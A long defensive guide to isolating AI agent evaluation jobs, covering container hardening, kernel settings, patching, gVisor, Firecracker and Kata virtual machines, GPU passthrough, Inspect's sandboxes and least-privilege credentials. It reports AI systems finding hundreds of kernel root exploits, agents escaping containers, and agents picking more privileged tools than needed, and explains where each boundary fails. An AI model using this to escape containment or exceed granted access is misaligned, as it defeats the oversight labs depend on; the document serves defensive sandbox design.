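A **seccomp** filter is a list of rules that the kernel uses to allow or refuse each system call from a process, or to kill the process. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, applies a default filter that disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls, leaving well over 200 available. Docker's documentation calls this "moderately protective". The CIS Benchmarks, configuration checklists published by the Center for Internet Security, also recommend running containers under a seccomp filter. Datadog's *Incoming system calls should be filtered using enabled Seccomp profiles* restates that recommendation and puts the number of blocked calls at about 50. The counts probably differ because Docker revises the filter occasionally.

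Datadog, a monitoring company, demonstrates the effect with `unshare`, a command that creates namespaces. In a standard Docker container, the kernel refuses the command. When Datadog starts the container with the filter turned off, the same command succeeds. Kubernetes applies no seccomp filter unless the pod requests one or an administrator has turned on a default, so the example job has to ask for it:

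```yaml
securityContext:
  runAsNonRoot: true
  allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
  capabilities:
    drop: ["ALL"]
  seccompProfile:
    type: RuntimeDefault
```

The last two lines request the container software's default filter. A lab could write a tighter one by recording which system calls the job makes and allowing only those. That works well for a service that does the same thing every day. But an agent chooses its own tools, and if the filter blocked one of them, the results would look as if the agent had failed.

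The `capabilities` lines concern the rights of root, which Linux divides into about 40 capabilities. One lets a process configure the network, for example, and another lets it load kernel modules. XBOW's exploit required the network capability, so it would not have worked in a container without that capability. Running Python on a GPU requires no capabilities. Dropping them breaks system package managers, which expect to change file ownership, but the agent can still install Python packages into its own directory. Fast networking between GPU machines may need the capability to lock memory in place, so a multi-machine training job might have to keep that one.

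`allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` sets a flag called `no_new_privs`. Some programs, such as `sudo`, run with more rights than the user who starts them. Once a process has the flag, neither it nor any program it starts can gain rights this way, and nothing can remove the flag. This protects against badly written administrative tools, but it doesn't stop a kernel exploit that directly changes the kernel's record of the process's rights.

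### Confining programs

Ordinary file permissions let a file's owner decide who may read it. SELinux and AppArmor add rules that the owner can't override. SELinux attaches a label to every process and file and checks which labels may interact, while AppArmor lists the file paths that each program may use. If a configuration error exposes a host directory to a container, these rules can still prevent the agent from reading it. The Kubernetes hardening guide from the US National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends both, along with seccomp.

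SELinux sometimes blocks GPU containers from using the device files they need to access the GPU. A common workaround is to turn off SELinux labeling for the whole container, but this also stops SELinux from protecting the rest of the machine from the container. A rule that permits access only to the GPU's device files would solve the same problem at much lower risk.

Landlock lets a program restrict itself without administrator privileges. The program that runs the agent's commands could use it to limit each command to read access to the Python libraries and write access to a single project directory. Commands inherit these limits and can't loosen them. The lab would also have to allow access to temporary files and to the cache where NVIDIA's software stores compiled GPU code, or some jobs would fail or run slowly.

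Seccomp, SELinux and Landlock are all part of the kernel they help protect, so one exploit that takes over the kernel can defeat all three.

### Making flaws harder to use

Developers can also build the kernel so that a flaw is less useful to an attacker. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* page describes defenses designed for a severe case, in which an attacker without privileges can already read and write any part of the kernel's memory. Most real flaws give an attacker less access.

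Address randomization places the kernel at a different memory location each time the machine starts, so an attacker doesn't know which address to overwrite. The main part of the kernel moves as a block, so one leaked address can reveal the rest. Leaks are not rare. OpenAI's October run produced 291 demonstrations of flaws that leak information, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

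Control-flow integrity guards against a common next step, in which an attacker changes which function the kernel runs. The kernel often looks up functions in memory, and an attacker who overwrites an entry there can make the kernel run other code. With this protection, the kernel first checks that the target is a function of the expected type. Vendor drivers must be compatible with the check, and when Linux adopted Intel's hardware version, some NVIDIA drivers failed until users turned it off. An attacker can avoid the check by changing only data, such as the user ID in a process's record. OpenAI reports that its agents used at least 10 exploitation techniques new to its researchers, five of which altered only data.

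Memory initialization fills memory with zeros when the kernel allocates it, when the kernel frees it, or both. This prevents one program from reading data another left behind and makes some errors harmless. According to the kernel's configuration notes, zeroing on allocation typically slows the system by less than 1 percent, and zeroing on release by 3 to 5 percent. Neither option clears the GPU's own memory, which is the driver's responsibility.

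### Protecting the kernel's own integrity

An intruder who has root often wants to modify the kernel to hide or survive a reboot. Secure Boot makes this harder. The machine's firmware checks a digital signature on the boot loader, which checks the kernel, and the kernel can refuse any module without a valid signature. Lockdown mode blocks other ways for root to change the running kernel, and its stricter setting also stops root from reading kernel memory.

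NVIDIA's driver is again the main complication. If a lab builds the driver on its own machines, it has to sign it with a key that those machines trust. The lab should keep that key off the GPU machines, because an intruder who found it there could sign a malicious module. These measures don't prevent an exploit from taking over a running kernel, but they make a reboot much more likely to restore a clean one.

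### Settings for the GPU machine

The settings below apply to the whole machine. The last four are options that the administrator passes to the kernel at startup.

| Setting | Effect | What it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `kernel.modules_disabled=1` | Blocks new modules until reboot | The GPU, if part of the NVIDIA driver hasn't loaded yet |
| `kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled=1` | Limits BPF to privileged programs | BPF tracing by researchers without administrator rights |
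| `kernel.io_uring_disabled=2` | Turns off io_uring | Some databases and storage benchmarks |
| `user.max_user_namespaces=0` | Blocks new user namespaces | Containers that run without root, and the sandboxes built into web browsers |
| `kernel.perf_event_paranoid=3` | Limits performance monitoring to privileged programs | The `perf` profiler, and CPU sampling in NVIDIA's Nsight Systems |
| `kernel.yama.ptrace_scope=2` | Lets only administrators trace other programs | Debuggers such as `gdb` and `cuda-gdb` |
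| `kernel.kptr_restrict=2` | Hides kernel addresses | Names of kernel functions in profiles |
| `kernel.dmesg_restrict=1` | Hides the kernel log | Researchers' view of GPU error messages |
| `init_on_alloc=1` | Zeroes memory on allocation | Nothing, but slows some jobs slightly |
| `init_on_free=1` | Zeroes memory on release | Nothing, but slows memory-heavy jobs |
| `module.sig_enforce=1` | Requires signed modules | Vendor drivers that the lab hasn't signed |
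| `lockdown=confidentiality` | Stops root from changing or reading kernel memory | Kernel tracing, including some security monitors |

The Kernel Self Protection Project, a group that works on Linux defenses, publishes the best-known list of such options. Its *Recommended Settings* describes them as suited to "a particularly paranoid system" and points to kernel-hardening-checker, a tool for comparing a machine with recommended values. An annotated configuration file hosted by Hack Liberty marks the two settings that hide addresses and the log as the project's recommendations. Some values don't work on every system. For example, Debian and Ubuntu support level 3 for performance monitoring, but the standard kernel does not. Settings typed at the command line disappear at the next reboot. Ubuntu's *Dangerous sysctls* recommends storing them in files under `/etc/sysctl.d/`.

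Blocking profilers is a drawback for the example job, which measures how well an agent can speed up slow code. A human engineer would probably start by profiling the code. The agent can still find slow functions with Python's built-in profiler, which needs no special access to the kernel. Detailed GPU measurements are harder to provide because NVIDIA's driver restricts its performance counters to administrators by default. If the evaluation depends on them, the lab could relax those restrictions on a machine that runs one job at a time and holds nothing else of value.

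### Patching

The other measures leave a flaw in place and make it harder to reach or use. A patch removes the flaw, but only after someone has found the flaw, written a fix and installed it on the machine. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than it has sped up installing fixes.

Help Net Security reports that agents in OpenAI's run listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours, and other agents then reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. The run ended with 948 distinct flaws that gave an ordinary user root access on a stock desktop system. Each cost $1,279 in API credits, not counting the staff who built the system and reviewed its findings. Three months earlier, in July 2026, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each, according to OpenAI.

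Ten days after the October scan began, developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of Linux and prepared fixes for 43 more. Another 299 were under public discussion, where attackers could also read about them. Distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux then have to adapt each fix to the older kernels their customers run. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported in October that both still lacked a fix for a flaw that was already public. Anthropic said it had used the flaw to run commands as root on servers that use MPTCP, an extension that sends one connection over several network paths. A lab that doesn't need MPTCP can turn it off while it waits for the fix.

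Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model could turn known flaws that were not yet widely patched into working exploits. So the time to install a patch may now be closer to hours or days than to the weeks many organizations allow.

Counts of published flaws support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) cites Google's threat researchers, whose count of new vulnerabilities across all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. For the Linux kernel alone, Cybernews quotes a count of 5,976 since the start of the year from Depthfirst, which sells AI security tools. Kernel developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security, so most of these flaws would not give an attacker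 root. According to SecurityWeek, CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have actually used contains only just over two dozen in the Linux kernel, although it cannot include flaws whose use went unnoticed.

GPU machines are slow to patch because a new kernel usually requires rebuilding and retesting the driver, and a reboot interrupts any training run in progress. Live patching can replace faulty functions without a reboot, but it can't handle every fix. The `kernel.modules_disabled=1` setting described above also blocks live patches, because they are loaded as modules.

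Evaluation machines are easier to keep patched because their jobs are usually short, so a lab can restart them between runs from a freshly patched image. The lab also has good reason to patch them first. OpenAI's researchers warn that, for a well-resourced attacker, an ordinary account on an unpatched system should count as "functionally equivalent to root access", and the example job gives an agent such an account.

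### A flaw in a call that the job needs

Patching can't address a flaw that defenders don't know about, nor can filtering block a system call that the job needs. Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, describes a flaw that neither measure would have stopped. It was in futex, a feature threads use to wait for one another, and it went unnoticed for about 15 years until an AI system at Nebula Security found it. The researchers reported that an ordinary user could become root in about five seconds, with a 97 percent success rate on vulnerable systems, and that the flaw also allowed container escapes.

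If the example job had run on such a machine before the discovery, most of the settings above would have made no difference. Python and its numerical libraries use futex constantly, so a filter that blocked it would break the job. Dropping capabilities wouldn't have helped either, because the exploit didn't need any. The GPU driver creates a similar exposure. The job has to send it requests through the ioctl system call, and the driver handles them with the kernel's full privileges. Seccomp can check the number that identifies a request, but it can't inspect data that the request points to.

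It is hard to measure how much hardening helps against an attacker who can search for unknown flaws. OpenAI also ran its system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a hardened kernel with a smaller attack surface. The system found 21 root exploits there, against 948 on the desktop system, but the hardened run cost only $32,936, about a 37th as much. Each exploit cost roughly $1,570, about a quarter more than on the desktop. The runs were separate and differed in more than the kernel, and OpenAI may have spent less partly because there was less code to search. Still, the figures don't show that hardening made exploits scarce or expensive for a capable AI system.

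Outside researchers also still succeed against kernelCTF, which had accepted 26 confirmed exploits of previously unknown flaws in 2026 by the time OpenAI published its results. OpenAI recommends adding isolation tools such as Firecracker, which runs workloads in small virtual machines, and gVisor, which handles most of a program's system calls itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel.

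## When is a container too weak, and what does a stronger boundary cost?

A container is too weak when the code inside might exploit the host's kernel and the host holds something the lab must not lose. If the host holds only the agent's own files, an exploit gains the agent little, but on a shared host it exposes every other container. After OpenAI's 948 root exploits, it is hard to assume that a capable agent won't find one. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that in a March 2026 study by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents escaped containers only through known weaknesses. Later events, including the breach of a virtual machine at OpenAI in July, have made that finding out of date.

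### One system call, five boundaries

Suppose the agent in the example job has timed its code and is saving the results to a file. Python makes the `write` system call, a request for a kernel to put bytes into an open file. The boundary around the job determines what happens next.

In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the program's system calls. When the program writes to a file, and the seccomp filter allows the call, the host's file system code copies the bytes into memory and later stores them on disk. An attacker has to defeat only the host kernel, and can try every call that the filter permits. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains why Amazon moved Lambda, a service that runs small programs for customers, from containers to small virtual machines. It cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 system calls and 52 kinds of ioctl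 request to run without problems, so a filter that allows far fewer starts to break ordinary software.

gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that intercepts the `write` call and does most of a kernel's work itself. When it needs the host for something like disk access, Docker explains, it translates the request into a heavily restricted call. An attacker must find a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host kernel that the Sentry's few permitted calls can trigger. The 15-year-old futex flaw shows the benefit. The Sentry handles a program's futex requests itself, so a crafted request would not reach the host's faulty code directly. But all the sandboxes on the machine still depend on one host kernel, and some software fails because gVisor doesn't reproduce every Linux feature.

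In a small virtual machine, a guest kernel handles the `write` call. With Firecracker, Amazon's software for running such machines, the guest kernel turns the call into a request to store blocks of data on a virtual disk. A host program called the virtual machine monitor receives the request and asks the host kernel to store the blocks, so the host never handles the agent's file operations. Agache and colleagues chose this design because file systems are large and complex, and sharing one with the guest would expose more of the host kernel.

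Kata Containers packages virtual machines so that Kubernetes can start them like ordinary containers. According to the vendor guide *Sandbox runtime*, Kata can use several monitors, including Firecracker and the older, general-purpose QEMU.

An agent that becomes root in the guest still has to find a flaw in the virtual machine monitor or in KVM to escape to the host. KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines on the processor's virtualization hardware. Firecracker, one such monitor, has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU has more than 1.4 million. A sandbox called the jailer allows Firecracker only 24 system calls and 30 kinds of ioctl request, which limits how an attacker who took over the monitor could attack the host kernel. A flaw in KVM could let an attacker bypass both Firecracker and the jailer, because KVM's 120,000 lines of code run inside the host kernel.

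Virtual machines on one host also share processor hardware, and small differences in timing can leak data between them. Agache and colleagues recommend several countermeasures, including turning off hyperthreading, which runs two streams of instructions on one processor core.

On a dedicated physical machine, the `write` call goes straight to the kernel, as it does in a container, but no other job uses that kernel. An attacker who takes over the machine must get through the network controls, shared storage or the management computer to reach anything else. The machine's firmware remains exposed, and malicious code there can survive an operating system reinstall and affect the next job.

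On a machine with no network connection, the call works the same way, but the file stays on the disk until someone physically carries it out. An attacker has to use whatever people bring in or take away, such as a drive of packages or results. The example job loses both its connections, so the lab must install the packages in advance and put a copy of the model on the machine. This places the weights next to the agent, and for most evaluations that risk outweighs the benefit of disconnecting the machine.

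### A test of two kinds of boundary

Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) compares three pods running the same coding agent. The first is a Kata virtual machine that doesn't filter outbound traffic. The second is an ordinary container inside OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, which applies seccomp and Landlock and filters outbound traffic. The third combines Kata with OpenShell.

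In each pod, Red Hat then ran an exploit for a known kernel flaw. In the pod with OpenShell alone, the exploit changed data that another container on the same host could read, even though all of OpenShell's protections were active. The exploit failed in both pods that used Kata.

An attempt to steal data succeeded only in the pod with Kata alone, which sent its environment variables to a listening server. These variables can include API keys. OpenShell blocked the same request in the other two pods. The pod that combined Kata and OpenShell was the only one to stop both attacks.

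Red Hat sells the Kata-based product, chose the attacks, and tested only one kernel flaw, so the results don't show how often a virtual machine would withstand a determined agent. They do show that egress rules can't protect a shared kernel and are still needed when the agent runs in a virtual machine.

### What stronger boundaries cost

In 2020, Agache and colleagues measured Firecracker on a 48-core server and found that it could start a virtual machine and reach the application's code in less than 125 milliseconds. When 50 virtual machines started at once with their settings already loaded, 99 percent were ready within 146 milliseconds. QEMU took about twice as long as Firecracker when machines started one at a time. The choice of guest kernel mattered more, since Ubuntu's standard kernel added about 900 milliseconds.

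Each Firecracker machine used about 3 megabytes of memory beyond what the guest received, compared with 131 megabytes for QEMU. For 1,000 copies of a job like the example, but without a GPU, that overhead would total about 3 gigabytes with Firecracker and 131 gigabytes with QEMU. At Firecracker's top rate of 150 starts per second on one host, all 1,000 could start in about seven seconds if the host had enough memory for the jobs.

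Once running, Firecracker barely slowed the processor, but it slowed disks and networks much more. The server's disks could handle more than 340,000 small reads per second, but a guest got only about 13,000 because Firecracker processed them one at a time. A job that waited for each read before requesting the next would have slowed much less, because even a slow read took only 49 microseconds longer than on the bare machine. A single incoming network stream fell from 44 to about 16 gigabits per second. These figures describe software from 2020, and Agache and colleagues expected to improve the disk results. Docker now describes the performance of its own small virtual machines for coding agents as identical to the host's. Docker sells that product, so a lab should time its own jobs before relying on the claim.

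gVisor's cost depends on how often a program makes system calls. If a job takes t seconds in an ordinary container and makes n calls, each of which gVisor delays by d seconds, then

slowdown = 1 + (n × d) / t

If gVisor added a hypothetical 5 microseconds to each system call, a 60-second calculation that makes 100,000 calls would slow down by less than 1 percent. A 5-second package installation that makes 500,000 calls would take 50 percent longer. In practice the delay varies by call, and opening files tends to be slow because another gVisor process often has to check the request.

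Uneven delays can also distort the speedups that the example job measures. If file operations take longer inside the sandbox, an agent that removes them will show a larger speedup than it would on an ordinary machine. The lab should time the original and improved code inside the same boundary, and should not compare the resulting speedup with those measured inside a different boundary.

A dedicated physical machine doesn't slow the job, but restarting and reinstalling it takes minutes, and its spare capacity goes unused. Amazon promised Lambda's virtual machines up to ten times the memory and processor capacity its servers had, because few customers use their full share at once. A lab that gives each job its own server can't share capacity this way. A lab may also need whole servers to run Kata on Amazon's cloud, where *Sandbox runtime* requires bare-metal machines for it.

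### Why GPUs make isolation harder

The GPU driver runs in the host's kernel and accepts many types of requests, which a container sends to it directly. gVisor can check these requests and forward the ones it recognizes, but the host's driver still has to process the forwarded requests. gVisor therefore protects the host less for the example job than it would for a job that uses only the CPU.

A virtual machine can avoid this through **device passthrough**, in which the host gives a whole GPU to one guest. The driver then runs in the guest's kernel, so a flaw in it gives the agent control of only the guest.

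The GPU creates a new risk because it can copy data to and from main memory without involving the processor. An agent that controlled the guest could use the GPU to read or overwrite the host's memory. The **IOMMU**, a hardware unit between devices and memory, prevents this. The host gives it a table of the guest's memory, and the IOMMU translates every address the GPU requests and blocks any that the table doesn't cover. If the lab leaves the IOMMU off or fills in the table incorrectly, the virtual machine offers little protection. Some devices can bypass the IOMMU and exchange data directly, so the lab has to assign those to the same guest.

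Passthrough removes some of the advantages of small virtual machines. The GPU may access any part of the guest's memory at any time, so the host generally has to reserve all of it from the start. The version of Firecracker that Agache and colleagues describe can't use passthrough because it leaves out support for PCI, the standard connection for GPUs. Kata with QEMU can, but its monitor is much larger. The lab also has to reset the GPU between jobs so that one guest can't read what another left in the GPU's memory.

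Giving every job a whole GPU is expensive. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides some data-center GPUs into as many as seven partitions, each with its own memory and processing units. Time-slicing, which is more flexible, lets jobs take turns on one GPU but doesn't divide its memory in hardware. Partitions still share a chip and its firmware, so a lab shouldn't put an untrusted agent on one partition and valuable weights on another.

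Confidential computing protects a workload from its host. It encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host's administrators can't read it, and recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection to data that moves between the processor and the GPU. The hardware can also produce a signed record of the software it started, which a key server can check before it releases the key that decrypts the model weights. Confidential computing suits inference servers better than evaluation sandboxes, where the main goal is to protect the host from the workload. In a sandbox, encryption would also make it harder for the lab to inspect what the agent is doing.

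The software that connects a GPU to a sandbox can also give an attacker a way out. In 2025, NVIDIA fixed a critical flaw in its Container Toolkit, which makes a host's GPUs available inside containers. A malicious container could exploit the flaw to take over the host. The toolkit needs high privileges while it prepares a container, so a bug in it can break isolation that the kernel would otherwise enforce.

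Newer sandboxes rely on similar supporting software. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* tells operators who want GPUs in OpenShell's Docker sandboxes to set up CDI, a standard for describing devices to container software. A lab should list every such component as part of the boundary and patch it as quickly as the kernel.

### The sandboxes in Inspect

AISI, the British government body that took part in the Oxford study, built Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. AISI has also helped METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt its sandboxes, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

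UK AISI's *Sandboxing* lists eight types:

| Type | Where the agent's commands run |
| --- | --- |
| `docker` | In containers on a Docker host |
| `k8s` | On a Kubernetes cluster |
| `daytona`, `modal` | In sandboxes run by the cloud companies of those names |
| `proxmox`, `vagrant` | In virtual machines |
| `openshell` | In NVIDIA's OpenShell, with file and network policies |
| `local` | On the machine that runs the evaluation, with no sandbox |

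UK AISI's *Sandboxes* warns that the `local` type is suitable only for an evaluation that already runs inside another sandbox. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* adds more options, including virtual machines on Amazon's cloud.

AISI offers Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines, for high-risk evaluations. Its guidance separately covers which tools the model gets, how well the sandbox protects the host, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. AISI also expects that agents may one day attack Inspect's own Python code from inside the sandbox, and METR's trusted runner faces the same danger.

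Inspect's default Docker configuration has no network access, but a lab can lose this protection without noticing. A researcher's custom configuration replaces Inspect's entirely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. Even a correct "no network" setting covers only processes inside the container, so Inspect's web search tool, which runs outside it, still works.

UK AISI advises against relying on a container's non-root user to contain a hostile model, because a capable model may become root. Inspect blocks shared directories that would let a container write to the host, but AISI warns that this check doesn't cover host devices, which can also give an agent access to the host. In a Docker sandbox, the example job's GPU would be one of those devices.

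### A scale for comparing sandboxes

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* tries to make products comparable. It scores seven layers, from the separation between agent and host to the logging of what the agent did. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. The examples below come from the accompanying scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

| Score | Strength of enforcement | Examples |
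| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | A program with all of its user's rights |
| 1 | Cooperative: the program can ignore the limit | Proxy settings that a program can bypass |
| 2 | Software outside the sandboxed program's control | A basic container |
| 3 | The kernel, through limits that nobody can loosen during the session | A container with seccomp or Landlock, or gVisor |
| 4 | Structural: hardware enforces the limit, or the thing to attack is absent | Firecracker, Kata, confidential virtual machines, or no network device |

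Scoring each layer separately reveals gaps that are easy to miss when a product is just called a "sandbox". For example, E2B, a cloud service built on Firecracker, scores 4 for separation from the host but only 1 for handling credentials, because the agent can read any secrets stored in its environment.

The scale is less reliable for choosing between mechanisms. It gives 3 to both gVisor and a container with seccomp, although a program in the container still makes system calls directly to the host kernel. The OpenShell pod in Red Hat's test used seccomp and Landlock, so it would also score 3, but the kernel exploit still reached another container. Confidential virtual machines and Firecracker share the top score but mainly protect against different parties.

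The taxonomy scores a combination of two products by taking the higher score at each layer. This ignores the possibility that both depend on the same kernel, although the scoring guide warns that protection inside a sandbox can't be stronger than the sandbox's own boundary. georgebuilds published the taxonomy as version 1.0, marked as pending community review. The scoring guide treats scores as preliminary if they are based only on documentation and source code.

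### Choosing the minimum boundary

The pairings below are judgments based on the evidence above, and all of them assume default-deny egress. A lab should move down a row if the host also holds model weights or another team's data.

| Workload | Main concern | Minimum boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab's own reviewed code, with no agent | Mistakes and ordinary bugs | Hardened container |
| Unreviewed packages or a weak agent, with no GPU | Known kernel exploits | gVisor |
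| A capable agent with shell tools, with or without a GPU | New kernel or driver exploits | Virtual machine on a host used only for evaluations, with any GPU passed through whole |
| A capable agent with reduced safeguards, or a test of hacking skills | Attacks on the virtual machine's own boundary | Virtual machine on a dedicated physical machine in a separate network zone |
| A test in which any outside connection could cause serious harm | The network itself | Dedicated machine with no network connection |

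The example job belongs in the third row. A fresh Kata virtual machine for each run, using QEMU and one whole GPU, suits it, on a host that runs only evaluations. The two permitted connections stay the same, and the lab enforces them outside the virtual machine, where an agent with root in the guest can't change the rules. The guest's kernel serves only this job, so the lab can allow profilers that it would block on a shared machine. The main drawback is that no other job can use the GPU during the run. A few extra seconds at startup hardly matter in an evaluation that lasts an hour. If the lab later turns off the agent's safeguards, the virtual machine should move to a physical machine of its own.

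## How is least privilege applied to researchers, services and AI agents?

Least privilege applies to the network rules that control which systems a workload can contact, the permissions that control what it may do there, and the permissions held by the researchers who start workloads.

**Authentication** establishes who or what is making a request, and **authorization** determines whether the request is allowed. Separate software often handles each. For example, SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying programs, and SPIRE implements it. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, explains that both deal only with authentication and leave access rights to other systems. A package gateway could therefore verify that a request comes from the example job and still let the job upload packages, if nobody has written a rule against it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) adds that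 a workload's identity doesn't show what the workload is about to do or whether that is safe.

### Roles, time limits and second approvals

Role-based access control groups permissions into roles, such as "evaluation researcher" or "storage administrator". When a researcher changes teams, an administrator changes one assignment instead of dozens of permissions. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* describes how administrators create roles and bind them to groups of staff or to programs. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends using roles to restrict who can start or modify model training.

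A role has to cover everything its holders regularly do, so it grants more access than any single task requires. Just-in-time access narrows what each person can do at a given moment. A researcher can't read a set of user records until she requests permission for a specific task, and that permission expires after a few hours. Someone who steals her login when she has no temporary permissions gains little, though he can still request access in her name. Security engineers call the goal of leaving nobody with permanent administrative rights "zero standing privilege".

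Two-person approval makes such a request harder to exploit. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed this as a design principle called "separation of privilege", arguing that a lock with two keys is safer because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. A lab could require two people to approve before anyone copies weights out of the weight store, opens a new outbound connection or adds an administrator.

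The second approval adds little unless the approver can see exactly what will happen. If the researcher can edit a script after her colleague approves it, the colleague may not have approved the version that runs. The two approvals also have to be independent. A help-desk employee who can reset both people's passwords could supply both approvals alone. An AI agent shouldn't count as the second person either, since whoever started the agent may be able to influence its answer.

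**Separation of duties** divides a sensitive process among people so that nobody controls all of it. For example, a lab might deny access to weights to the engineers who set its egress rules, and prevent the people who run the weight store from changing those rules. Stealing weights over the network would then take two corrupt employees or two stolen accounts, even if each action needs only one person. Administrators also shouldn't be able to erase records of their own actions, and RAND's controls include backup storage that prevents anyone from altering logs.

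### Proving identity without a stored password

A lab can keep the passwords its programs use to log in in a secrets manager, a server that provides them on request, but a program then needs a credential for the secrets manager. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) calls this first credential "secret zero" and argues that secrets managers concentrate secrets without eliminating them. Any program that reads secret zero can use it, and staff rarely replace it because a mistake could break everything that depends on it.

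SPIRE removes the need for secret zero by checking facts about the machine and the program. For the example job, it would work as follows:

1. When the machine starts, a SPIRE program on it proves to a central server which machine it is running on. On Amazon's cloud, it can present an identity document from Amazon. On the lab's own hardware, it can use a TPM, a security chip with a private key that nobody can copy out.
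2. The server returns the identities that workloads on this machine may have, along with the conditions for each.
3. The job starts and asks the local SPIRE program for an identity, without presenting a password.
4. The local program uses the kernel to find out which process is asking, and Kubernetes to find out which pod that process belongs to.
5. If the conditions match, the job receives a key and a certificate, which expire after an hour by default. SPIRE replaces them before then.

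The conditions for getting an identity can be strict. In Vega's example, a payment service gets one only if it runs on a machine in a particular security group, in the right namespace, under the right service account and from a specific container image.

These checks depend on accurate information from the host's kernel. An agent that took over the kernel could probably claim the identity of any workload registered on the same machine, which is another reason to run evaluations on dedicated hosts. A TPM doesn't solve this problem because, according to SPIFFE, it proves the machine's identity but not whether the machine is healthy.

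Kubernetes has its own, simpler system. Every pod runs under a **service account**, an identity for programs, while people have user accounts. Kubernetes normally places a signed token in the pod that names the pod and its service account. Roles bound to that account determine which requests the pod may make to the API server, the part of the control plane that receives commands. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the token lasts one hour by default and renews automatically. The API server stops accepting the token once the pod no longer exists.

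A workload can also use a signed identity to get permissions from a cloud company. It presents the identity to the cloud's login service, which checks the signature and returns temporary credentials for a **cloud role**, a named set of permissions that a program can take on. Amazon also lets the requester ask for fewer permissions than the role contains, so several jobs can share a role without each getting all of its permissions.

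### A policy for one training job

Suppose a training job needs to read one dataset and save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights, to one folder. On Amazon's cloud, the policy for its role could be this short:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-datasets/code-v3/*"
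    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/run-0417/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first rule lets the job read files in the dataset, and the second lets it write files to the checkpoint folder. Amazon denies any request that no rule allows, so the job can't list the dataset's files, and the lab has to give it a list. The job also can't read its own checkpoints. A job that must resume after a crash needs to read them, and the lab can allow this for the checkpoint folder alone.

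The job's permission to write checkpoints also lets it overwrite them, so an intruder who controls the job could replace good checkpoints with damaged ones. The lab can protect the good ones by turning on versioning, which keeps earlier copies that the job has no permission to delete.

An engineer in a hurry might instead write a single rule that allows `s3:*`, meaning every storage action, on every resource. The job would run equally well, and nobody would notice a difference until something went wrong. The broad rule would also have allowed the following:

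| Extra permission | What an intruder in the job could do |
| --- | --- |
| Read every bucket (a top-level storage container) | Copy other teams' weights, user records and test answers |
| Write to every bucket | Tamper with training data or replace another model's checkpoints |
| Delete files and their earlier versions | Destroy checkpoints that took weeks to compute |
| Change who may use a bucket | Give an outside account access that continues after the job ends |
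| Change logging settings | Stop recording who reads the files |

Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that wildcard permissions also cover object types that don't exist yet, so a software update can expand a role without anyone editing it.

The narrow policy can also give more people access than intended. A pod can run under any service account in its namespace, so anyone who can create pods in the training job's namespace can start one with the job's permissions. Kubernetes advises treating boundaries within a namespace as weak and using separate namespaces for workloads that need different levels of trust.

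### How long a stolen credential works

A stolen credential works until it expires or the lab revokes it, whichever comes first:

exposure = min(time until expiry, time until revocation)

If nobody notices the theft, a thief can use a stolen 90-day key for up to 2,160 hours, compared with at most one hour for a one-hour token. If the lab discovers the theft and revokes the key after three days, the thief has still had 72 hours of access.

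A short token lifetime protects less against an intruder who stays inside the workload, because the intruder receives each new token as it arrives. An hour can also be long enough to do serious damage, since a thief can copy 450 gigabytes in that time at 1 gigabit per second. Short-lived tokens therefore still need narrow permissions and egress limits.

Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver* also describes an important exception to the one-hour figure. An option that is on by default extends the tokens placed automatically in pods to as long as a year. It is meant to keep older programs working while clusters move to short-lived tokens. A configuration check from the security company Tenable recommends turning the option off because a lost or stolen token could otherwise remain valid for a long time.

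The API server still rejects a pod's token once the pod is deleted, which limits the danger for short evaluations. The extension matters more for pods that run for months. It also matters for services outside Kubernetes that check only a token's signature and expiry date, because they keep accepting the token after the pod is deleted. The example job never needs to send commands to Kubernetes, so the lab can keep the token out of its pod by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false`.

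### Why agents are a separate case

An administrator can write a policy for an ordinary service by studying what its code does, but an agent chooses its actions while it runs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that there is also no developer to write the agent's policy, only a user who describes a task in ordinary language and may know little about security. Agents don't reliably limit themselves, either. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), they often choose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would do.

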